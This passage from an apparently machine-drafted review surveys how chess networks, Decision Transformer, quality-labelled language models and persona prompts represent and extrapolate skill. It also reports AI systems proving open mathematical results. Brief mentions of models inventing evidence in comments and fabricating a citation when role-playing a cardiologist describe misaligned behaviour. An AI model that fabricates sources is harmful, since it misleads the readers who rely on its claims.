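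Jiao and colleagues then applied probes trained at one rating to activations produced at another. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points on average. The drop grew smoothly with the distance between the ratings, but even probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest. Jiao and colleagues describe this as a "small, continuous change" in how the network represents the board. One would expect such a change if the 11 categories lay along a scale, but not if each had its own way of representing a position.

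They retrained the output layer, which converts the activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate copy for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move dealt with that concept. The share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose to 82.8% when they trained the layer on activations at all ratings, and still reached 80.0% when they trained it only on activations at the highest rating.

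The original output layer is the same at every rating and doesn't receive the rating directly. It produced a blunder from the low-rating activations and the best move from the high-rating ones, although a new layer trained only on the high-rating activations could find the best move in both. The difference in play must therefore depend on a part of the activations that the new layers make little use of. This would fit a skill signal that is separate from the network's knowledge of the board and changes how that knowledge affects the move.

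The signal doesn't seem to suppress good moves through a single general mechanism, though. If it did, a layer that had learned to undo the suppression for one concept, such as rescuing threatened bishops, should also have played better in positions about other concepts, such as avoiding forks. Instead, these layers did worse in those positions than the original layer in every rating band except the lowest.

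This evidence is limited because training on a narrow group of positions can damage a layer's performance on other positions, even if the original network uses a single brake. Jiao and colleagues also warn that the output layer may not be where Maia-2 naturally adapts to the rating, which enters earlier in the network. Training one layer on many concepts and testing it on others would be a fairer test of a general brake.

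In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Amplifying the features linked to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so some of the missing skill can be restored one concept at a time.

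All of these positions come from a group selected by Jiao and colleagues. They kept only positions where Maia-2's predicted move switched once, from a worse move to the best one, as the rating rose. They also required the move predicted at the lowest rating to lower the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified. The selection guarantees that the rating has an orderly effect in every position, so the experiments can't show how common such an effect is. In Tang and colleagues' broader sample, only about 22% of positions had a single switch of this kind.

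The claim that knowledge stays intact is also limited, since the 172 concepts all describe the current board. Tang and colleagues' own probes recovered concepts close to the rules, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, about equally well at every rating. But after the rating entered the network, the probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position less well at low ratings than at high ones. A low rating seems to preserve the network's information about basic facts on the board but weaken its judgement of who is winning.

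### Where the extra skill comes from

Litman looked for the parts of Maia-3 that respond to the rating. He used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares of the board. He removed one head at a time and measured how much this changed the network's score for a particular move. He then calculated the average depth of the computation behind that move, weighting each layer by the effects of its heads.

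He started with forks in which a pawn, bishop, knight or rook attacks the king and queen at once. To keep the comparison fair, he used only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, 238 to 368 of them for each type of piece. He measured the steady deepening in steps of 100 rating points from 700 to 2500, and it totaled 0.88 layers for knights and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the other pieces.

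Most of the change came at low ratings. By Litman's figures, the first four steps, from 700 to 1100, account for 57% of the total for knights and between 47% and 69% for the other pieces. Maia-3's rating input lies on a straight line by design, but equal steps along that line have unequal effects inside the network, and training determined where those effects are largest.

The average combines heads whose contributions changed differently with rating. One head in the third layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Its attention suggests it picks out valuable pieces that an opponent might attack together. Two heads, in the sixth and eighth layers, contributed little to knight forks at low ratings, but their contributions grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose. At 2500, they accounted for about 30% of the combined effect of all heads. The sixth-layer head appears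 to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could attack them.

When given a higher rating, the model thus adds specialised computation to a basic step that it uses at every rating. If it had learned fully separate player types, we would expect it to switch from a beginner's circuit to an expert's instead. The rating also does more than strengthen or weaken a single circuit, because different heads matter at different ratings.

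Litman considered whether the network merely computes more deeply when it is more confident in a move. In the same positions, he examined the most likely move that left a piece open to capture. These blunders became less probable as the rating rose, but the computation behind them still moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. The computation behind quiet moves that created no threats also shifted. The rating therefore affects the network broadly, with a larger effect on some tactics. Difficulty doesn't explain which tactics shift more, since checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts.

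The smooth averages could still hide sudden changes. If a specialised head switched on abruptly at a different rating in each position, the average over several hundred positions would rise gradually. Curves for single positions would help distinguish this from a gradual change in every position. The results also come mainly from one size of network, though Litman reports that early tests on a smaller and a larger version gave consistent results.

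### One input is not one mechanism

These experiments suggest that one signal has many separate effects. Maia-2 and Maia-3 each receive a player's skill through a single input, which affects general-purpose heads, specialised heads and how the network uses individual concepts. These parts change together because the network learned from its training games that they belong together. Players who miss knight forks also tend to leave pieces undefended, so one rating helps predict both.

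This means that on the graded-competence reading, a single estimate of skill wouldn't require a single "quality circuit". In a language model, the estimate could have many local effects, such as checking a loop in code or tightening a paragraph, each with its own machinery. So finding separate machinery for separate skills would not refute the graded reading, which depends on whether one signal coordinates them. The designers of these chess models supplied that signal, whereas a language model would have to form it from the text.

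The time a player has left can also affect the quality of a model's moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added the players' remaining time as an input to a model based on Maia-3's design. In positions where a player had less than 5% of the starting time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%. With a comfortable clock in the same positions, the model's blunder rate fell to 9.0%. In a separate sample, its blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

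The rating stayed the same throughout, so the model has at least two graded inputs that affect the quality of its moves. A version without the clock blundered on 9.5% of moves in the same time-trouble positions. It had to average over hurried and unhurried players, so it played better than people who were short of time. *Matilda* (2026) separates another influence, again by design, by adding a vector for a player's individual style to a model that already takes the rating into account.

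A careless passage in a prompt could come from an unskilled author or from a skilled one in a hurry. A predictor with a single scale for quality would treat the two alike, while one with separate estimates of skill and time pressure could predict better writing from the hurried author once the pressure was off. Researchers could compare these possibilities in a chess model by lowering the player's rating in one set of runs and the remaining time in another until the blunder rates matched, then checking whether the model made the same mistakes and used the same attention heads in both.

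## Attempts to exceed the best author in the data

Allie played below 2500 when researchers asked it to play at that level, which some people on Lichess reach. A harder test is to ask a model for more skill than anyone in its training data has. Some models have outperformed every author they learned from, but they can do this in several ways, most of which don't involve a higher estimate of the author's skill.

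### How imitating a crowd can beat its best member

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that built Allie) studies models that score better on average than the best expert in their training data. It proves that a model can't do this by imitation alone if every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer and the model samples from its predictions without adjusting them.

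Suppose three players find the best move 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. A perfect predictor of their pooled games gives the best move the average probability, 70%, so it plays worse than the strongest of them. However many players there are, the average can't exceed the strongest player's rate.

The result changes if the model favours its more likely predictions. *Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens a predictor's probabilities before it samples. Usually, a temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the best move has a probability of 60% and four different blunders have 10% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 90%, and 0.25 raises it to 99.7%. Near zero, the model almost always plays its most likely move.

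Always picking the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote among the players. Suppose three players each find the best move in two of three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Each player is right two-thirds of the time, and so is a predictor that samples from their average. But in every position two of the three players choose the best move, so a predictor that always picks the most likely move is right in all three.

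Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on just one expert can outperform that expert. If a player knows the best move but sometimes picks one at random, the best move is still the most likely. The experts can also be weak overall. Suppose ten players each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and choose randomly among 30 legal moves in the rest. Each finds the best move 13% of the time. In the pooled games, the best move in any position has a probability of 13% and every other move has 3%, so a model that always chooses the most likely move plays perfectly.

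Voting lowers accuracy when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for a trap, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of the right move from 40% to 31%.

### Chess networks that outplayed their training data

To test this, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games and trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

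At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, they did not exceed their caps. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The expected chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that other weak players would not have made.

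The improvement came from cancelling errors. Nobody prompted the networks to play like a stronger player, and lowering the temperature doesn't change what a network infers about the author from a given prompt. A model that had only memorized registers would benefit in the same way, by giving the most common answer within a register. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

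An estimate of skill could still have contributed indirectly. Each good move is added to the game record, so after twenty good moves the network may infer a stronger player than it did at the start. If the register explanation is right, this estimate should rise no higher than the strongest kind of player in the data. A probe like Karvonen's, trained on games by players rated below 1000 and applied to these low-temperature games, could show whether it does.

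Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety at each higher cap. This measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique.

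Alternatively, the networks may have been too small. All three results are consistent with a ceiling of about 1500 for networks of this size. Karvonen's larger network had the same number of parameters and learned from stronger players, yet its results against Stockfish imply a rating of roughly 1400 to 1450. The two studies used different rating scales, so the match is only approximate. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help decide between the two explanations.

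### Experts who write about what they know

The proof that averaging can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might outperform the experts by giving them unequal weights, even at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. But lawyers write most legal text. If the lawyer wrote 95% of the legal answers in the training data and the cryptographer wrote 95% of the cryptography answers, a perfect predictor would be right 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87% of the time in both subjects.

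Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts *a* and *b*, they prove that it requires

E[(r<sub>a</sub>(x) − r<sub>b</sub>(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r<sub>a</sub>(x) is expert *a*'s expected score on question *x*, g(a | x) is the probability that *a* wrote the answer to it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions they answer better. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

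They tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, divided into 5,000 areas of expertise. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs written by simulated experts with different areas of knowledge. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model answered almost every question correctly, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. A separate experiment reproduced the majority vote. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model was right more than 80% of the time at a temperature of zero, but only about as often as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

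Skill selection is close to the register reading. The model recognises a legal question and answers as legal texts do. No author is good at everything, so the model can beat every individual author on a broad test without beating the best author on any single question. A beyond-range test therefore has to compare the model with the best available source on each kind of question.

A model can also combine what different authors know. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts from different areas of expertise, so no single simulated expert could answer them. A one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 got 34% right, compared with 20% for the better of two guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the intermediate step turns the problem back into skill selection, since each half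 has an expert who knows it.

No author in the data could have given these answers, yet nothing in the experiment represented a more skilled author. A model with only memorized registers may therefore reach conclusions found in none of them by drawing on one after another, so beating the best author isn't enough to show that a model has a graded scale. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that no source had.

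### Asking for a higher score than any on record

Some models take a score as an input, so it is easy to request a higher score than any in the training data. *Decision Transformer* (2021) applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. It belongs to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of recorded attempts, called episodes. An episode's return is the total reward collected during it.

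The researchers trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from the recent situations, the recent actions and the return still to come. At test time, they supplied the return they wanted. After each step, they subtracted the reward just received, so the input always gave the amount still needed.

Within the range of the data, achieved returns rose with requested returns in every task, and in some, including Pong and two simulated walking robots, the two matched almost perfectly. For a few games, such as Seaquest, the researchers requested returns above the best recorded episode, and they conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

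This is the most direct evidence so far that a skill setting can work beyond its training range, but Seaquest is an easy test because extending a trend among poor players is easier than exceeding experts. The model scored 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. The data came from one program recorded while it was learning to play, so the program still had plenty of room to improve in the direction it was already going.

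The researchers also tested whether asking for a high return merely makes the model copy the best episodes. They compared the model with others that had no return input and learned by plain imitation, either from the highest-scoring 10% of the data or from all of it. The table uses the same scale as before.

| Game | Model given a target return | Imitating the top 10% | Imitating all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
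| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In three of the four games, the model with a target did better than imitation of either kind, though in Seaquest the difference was within the margin of error. It seems to have learned useful things from bad episodes, as Maia-2 may have done from weaker players. But these datasets were small. In robot tasks with plentiful data, the model averaged 56.1 and imitation of the top 10% averaged 56.7, so a high target did about as well as selecting the best data.

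In another of its tests, the model greatly outperformed the random mover it learned from on average, but did no better than that mover's luckiest attempts. The task was to pick up a key in one room of a small grid world and later reach a door in another. The model learned from episodes of random movement, about 3% of which succeeded. When asked for success, it succeeded in 71.8% of attempts after training on 1,000 episodes and in 94.6% after 10,000. But about 30 of the 1,000 random episodes would have succeeded by luck, and imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well, at 69.9% and 95.1%.

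### When a high request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does when it fits unlimited data perfectly. If β(a | s) is how often action *a* was taken in situation *s* in the recordings, a request for return *g* makes the model choose *a* with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

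P(g | s, a) is the probability that an episode ends with return *g* after that action, and P(g | s) is the same probability before the action is known. Requesting a return therefore reweights recorded actions by how often each led to that return. If no episode had that return, the formula divides zero by zero. The training loss likewise doesn't determine what a model should write when asked to exceed the best author in the data.

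Asking a model for a high score can also favour luck over skill. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 0.9 takes the safe action, but a model asked for 1 gambles every time, because only the gamble ever returns 1, and averages only 0.1. Similarly, a spectacular chess win may follow from an unsound sacrifice that the opponent happened to misjudge. Invented evidence in LessWrong comments may have a similar cause, because high scores go to something that a model can be asked for but can't reliably produce.

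For environments that are nearly predictable, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the achieved return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the probability that a step has an unexpected result, α is the share of episodes that had the requested return, and *H* is the number of steps, each worth at most 1. With ten steps, an ε of 1 in 10,000 and an α of 1%, the shortfall is at most about 1 out of a possible 10. If only one episode in 10,000 had the requested return, the limit rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. The formula also gives no guarantee for a return that never occurred.

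High returns can be rare even when every good action is common. An author who makes each of 20 choices well a tenth of the time will almost never make all 20 well. A method that examines individual steps could learn each good choice separately and combine them, which researchers call trajectory stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that models conditioned on returns can't do this in general, even with unlimited data, because each label describes a whole episode. They conclude that the best episodes in the data fundamentally limit these models.

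Their experiments show that the form of the reward matters. Models had to learn to move a simulated object to a target, using data from random movements that drifted in another direction. Models conditioned on returns did well when the reward increased gradually as the object approached the target, because they could learn from partial successes. They failed when a ring of penalties surrounded the target, because almost every recorded path that reached it had also collected penalties. A graded estimate of an author's skill would depend on similar evidence from mediocre work.

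The mathematics allows some extrapolation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a sufficiently simple and well-structured model can use episodes with low returns to learn about high ones, which may be what happened in Seaquest. But that kind of generalization depends on the regularities the network finds, and there is no guarantee that asking for a higher return than any in the data will have the intended effect.

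Later work has been cautious about requesting unrealistic returns. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) describes a version that first predicts how likely each return is in the current situation, then picks an optimistic value from that prediction, so the requested return is high but still plausible under the model's predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls stitching "the central limitation" of these models and covers variants designed to overcome it.

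### Quality labels on training text

Language model researchers have also tried the remedy that Chen and colleagues suggested for Codex, which is to label the training text by quality and then ask for the best label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues automatically scored pieces of text for properties such as toxicity and whether Python code followed a style guide. They put one marker before pieces that scored above a threshold and another before the rest. When they later asked for text with the "good" marker, the rate of undesirable output was up to ten times lower than with ordinary training.

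These labels are separate tags by design, and neither means "better than good". More detailed labels could form a scale, as Maia-2's rating categories did, but studies of such labels have mostly tested whether they speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores had no clear benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality labels could help. A label that speeds up training must help the model predict the text, but this doesn't show that the model places the labels in order or could use a label higher than any in its training data.

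In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues tested a label that no training document had. They trained models on documents preceded by their web addresses, then added an invented address, factquizmaster.com, to a prompt. This improved the answers to general-knowledge questions, presumably because the model used the familiar words in the address. A new label can therefore work by suggesting a recognisable kind of text, as the register reading predicts, without indicating more skill than the data contains.

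There is also a way to go past the top label without having a higher one. Guidance, a technique borrowed from image generators, compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

p<sub>w</sub>(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) [p(y | x, good) / p(y | x)]<sup>w</sup>

The symbol ∝ means that the right side is rescaled to add up to 1. A weight *w* of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for good text. If the right answer to a two-way question has a probability of 60% without the label and 80% with it, a *w* of 2 raises the probability to 91%, which is higher than in the good text.

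Guidance needs only two sets of predictions, although it looks like a skill setting turned past its maximum. Like a low temperature, it favours answers that were already likely under the model's predictions for good text. It also exaggerates anything else that distinguishes good text from ordinary text, such as longer words or more citations. Better output under guidance is therefore weak evidence that the network has a scale of quality.

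### Results that no human author had

AI systems have now proved mathematical results that no human author had. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form is true for some assignment of true or false to its *n* variables. It held that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case.

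The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm runs in time

(n + m)<sup>O(1)</sup> · 2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>

where *m* is the number of clauses in the formula and O(·) hides constant factors. As *n* grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. OpenAI also released a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with a slightly weaker bound. The result doesn't give faster algorithms for every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it adds nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example.

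Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Such an algorithm would refute the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT can't be solved that fast. The paper's references range from satisfiability to tensors and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This breadth would fit a model that combines knowledge from specialists who rarely work together, though a list of references can't show how the model found the algorithm.

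These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that a model trained on human text can never do better than the people who wrote that text. They help much less in deciding between the two explanations, because several things besides a skill setting could have produced them.

The systems made many attempts and checked them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In Anthropic's account of a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks.

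Suppose an attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which a reliable checker can identify. Repeated attempts don't improve the model's typical output or its estimate of the author. Real agents share their findings, so their attempts aren't independent, but selection can still turn rare successes into published results.

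Large numbers of agents weren't always necessary. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all of a set of 372 results. But one agent can also try and discard many ideas before it answers. Outsiders have discussed only one prompt in detail. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was meant to get the model to put in the work the problem needed. The prompt also included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents.

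### What the laboratories disclose about training

The companies have said little about how they trained these models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, attributes its results to an "internal frontier model". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its public model at the time. Anthropic's statement on the 3-SAT algorithm covers how the model found the result but not how Anthropic trained it.

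Information about earlier models is also limited. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired training data. For its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI listed only broad sources, such as public web data, licensed data and material from users and human trainers. It was more open about gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in 2025. OpenAI first trained them to predict trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science and programming, and then used reinforcement learning to improve their step-by-step reasoning.

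The unreleased models probably went through similar reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The scores supply information that the original text didn't contain. Reinforcement learning can reward a proof better than any in the training text, whereas such a proof has no effect on the prediction loss. Training can therefore make a model better than the best author in its data, even if its original estimate of skill stopped at that author's level.

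AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, so its strength is not evidence that a network trained to predict human games can play at a higher level when given a higher rating. The mathematical systems are harder to interpret because they began with human text. Reinforcement learning might have extended a skill scale that the model already had, taught it new methods, or made it consistently use one format it had learned from text, and the finished proofs would look much the same in each case.

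The results remove one objection to the graded-competence reading, which is that a request for superhuman mathematics could fail because the network lacks the ability. Networks with that ability now exist. To find out whether training on prediction alone produces a skill setting that extends beyond human authors, researchers would need to test a model before reinforcement learning. They would vary the skill suggested by the prompt, keep the temperature and number of attempts fixed, and select answers without a checker.

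Researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment in chess. They would train a network with Allie's continuous rating input only on games by players rated up to 1000, then request a rating of 1200 and sample at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' network with the same cap reached about 1500 at a low temperature, so a network of that size should be capable of playing at 1200. If the new network played better when given a higher rating, neither voting nor search could explain the improvement.

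## Asking language models to act as experts, novices and students

Allie and Maia-3 receive a player's rating as a number. Language models have no such input, so people usually request a level of skill in words, for example by telling a model that it is an expert in physics or a pupil who struggles with fractions. Researchers call such a description a persona, and it provides *instructed competence* because it states the level. The buggy solutions in the Codex experiment provided *implied competence*, because the code itself was the only evidence of skill. Most research on personas has tested chat models, which developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

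### Expert roles and levels of education

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes three standards for personas. The *expertise advantage* is a model's accuracy when acting as an expert minus its accuracy without a persona, and it should not be negative. *Robustness* is the same difference for the worst-performing of a group of irrelevant personas, such as names or favourite colours, and it should be zero. *Fidelity* measures whether accuracy rises with the persona's stated level of education or expertise.

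Fidelity is the number of pairs of levels in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate, make 15 pairs. If only the top two levels swap places, fidelity is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Fidelity measures the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so accuracies a tenth of a point apart could still score a perfect 1.

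The study tested nine chat models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt called it an expert in the particular area of each question. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11% when the prompt called it an expert in a very narrow field.

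Irrelevant details significantly changed accuracy in 14 to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The measure uses the worst of twelve names, so it overstates the effect of a typical one. But a separate analysis also found that irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average.

The education level stated in the prompt had a small effect on accuracy. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the stated level in 51 to 88% of tasks, while the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. On average, each extra level added 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from "uneducated" to graduate. This is far less than the gap one would expect between real people on questions about law or physics. The graduate persona's accuracy also didn't fit the expected order.

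The middle levels of education mostly produced middling accuracy, but these are averages, so they are weak evidence on the intermediate-level test.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also compared experts in a task's own subject with experts in related and unrelated subjects, which resembles a cross-domain test. In most tasks the three did about equally well, and each step closer to the subject added only 0.2 points on average. If the label "expert in history" raised a general estimate of skill, it would help with algebra too, and the three kinds of expert would do about equally well. But they would also do about equally well if expert labels had little effect, and the effects here were small.

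*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) also found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Compared with using no persona, personas of experts in the wrong subject sometimes reduced accuracy, and layperson, young child and toddler personas often did. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the report, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first appeared.

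Karvonen's chess networks showed a similar asymmetry in games from the normal starting position, probably because they too were already close to their limit.

### More expert, less obedient

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions may miss what an expert role changes. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that role labels had small, unpredictable effects on this accuracy, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Ji and colleagues studied open-ended tasks instead. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and made two versions of each task, identical except for the role. They extended each version into a conversation of three to five turns. Another language model then graded the answers against a checklist written without reference to the role.

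Assigning an expert role increased the expert depth of the answers in seven of the eight models, by 18 to 20 percentage points in the four Qwen models, 8 in GPT-5.4 and 1 in Llama-3.3-70B. Claims about the subject also became more accurate in seven models, by up to 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception on both measures. But all eight models became worse at following explicit rules, such as those about format, length and required words, by 17 to 30 points. In one example, a model told it was a cardiologist wrote a more expert hospital guideline for treating heart failure, but it also invented a reference and broke a formatting rule.

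A switch of register would explain this mixture well. Clinical guidelines have depth and citations, but people don't normally write them under a ban on commas. A general rise in quality should not have made the models less careful about rules. But obeying such a ban is not part of a cardiologist's skill, so an estimate of medical competence could rise without improving compliance with the ban. The increase in accurate claims fits the graded-competence explanation better, although it was smaller than the increase in depth and a model graded the accuracy.

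### How researchers score a simulated student

Evidence about lower levels of competence comes mainly from education research. Teachers could practise on simulated students, and exam writers could use them to find out how hard a question is before real students see it. Both uses require a model to make the same kinds of mistakes as students, and as many of them.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares language models with real test takers in three ways. It tests whether a language model spreads its probability over the answer options as people spread their choices, whether the same questions are hard for both, and whether the language model's chance of a right answer matches what a standard statistical model of test takers predicts. None of the 18 chat models it examined was reliable enough to replace students in a trial of new questions.

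*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with individual people, using records from 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students. The researchers checked how often a model chose the player's actual move or the student's answer, and whether its essays had the same kinds of errors as the learner's. With a chess player's recent history in the prompt, GPT-5.4 predicted 23% of moves, compared with 45% for Maia-2 and 51% for a small language model the researchers had trained on players' records.

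The gap was much smaller in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 scored 61% and the trained model 64%. But a model that always gives the right answer will match a student whenever the student is right, so the 61% could reflect good imitation or ordinary competence. In chess, GPT-5.4 may simply have been poor at predicting human moves.

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching the number of mistakes a student makes does not reproduce the pattern of those mistakes. Its simulator gives each imaginary student a separate chance of knowing each of 864 facts and steps in algebra. Random draws determine whether the student gets a question right, and a language model then writes the student's explanation. For comparison, the researchers scattered the same number of mistakes at random over the questions. The two versions had almost the same accuracy. But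 for a student with gaps in the early material, the simulator's error rate was 22 percentage points higher on the weak skill than on the others, compared with 6 points for the scattered mistakes.

### Does accuracy follow the requested level?

An and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to simulate students directly, using 377 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of their student profiles.

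| Method | Near-expert | Average | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the student described | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Answer as a student at a numbered level | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| Predict the answer of a student with the listed skills | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 |
| An and colleagues' simulator | 85.2 | 57.8 | 44.1 |

The order is right in every row, but the prompts produce differences that are much too small. (The simulator's range is wide because its designers set the probabilities.) Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini varied even less, answering more than 99% correctly for every student described.

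Asking the model to predict a student's answers worked better than asking it to play the student. Prediction is closer to what a language model originally learned to do, and it lets a chat model remain a capable assistant that answers correctly by reproducing the student's mistake. Even so, the mistakes were hardly more common on the student's weak skills than on the strong ones, with differences of 1 and 3 percentage points for the two students whose gaps in knowledge were in particular topics.

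An and colleagues also write that the prompts tested in *PS²* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) "invert orderings at five to seven levels". *PS²* itself makes a weaker claim. Liu and colleagues used small Llama models and mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi, with three, five or seven levels of proficiency. They report that students at lower levels "sometimes" did better than students at higher ones when the scale was fine-grained, which means that some levels changed places without the whole order reversing.

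Chance could cause some of these swaps. Even if all 422 questions in the dataset counted toward each score, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If seven levels covered a range of 10 points, neighbouring levels would be less than 2 points apart on average, and some would probably swap places even if the model had a perfectly graded scale.

The worst case, in which the lowest level had the highest accuracy, has another explanation. It occurred with a type of prompt that set the level by listing more or fewer pieces of mathematical knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the long lists distracting the model from the question. The prompt meant to describe the weakest student had the shortest list, so it probably distracted the model least.

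Their own method does without a description of the student. It combines a strong model with a weaker one that they had trained on typical student mistakes. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The method blends the two models' scores:

z(p) = (1 − p) z<sub>weak</sub> + p z<sub>strong</sub>

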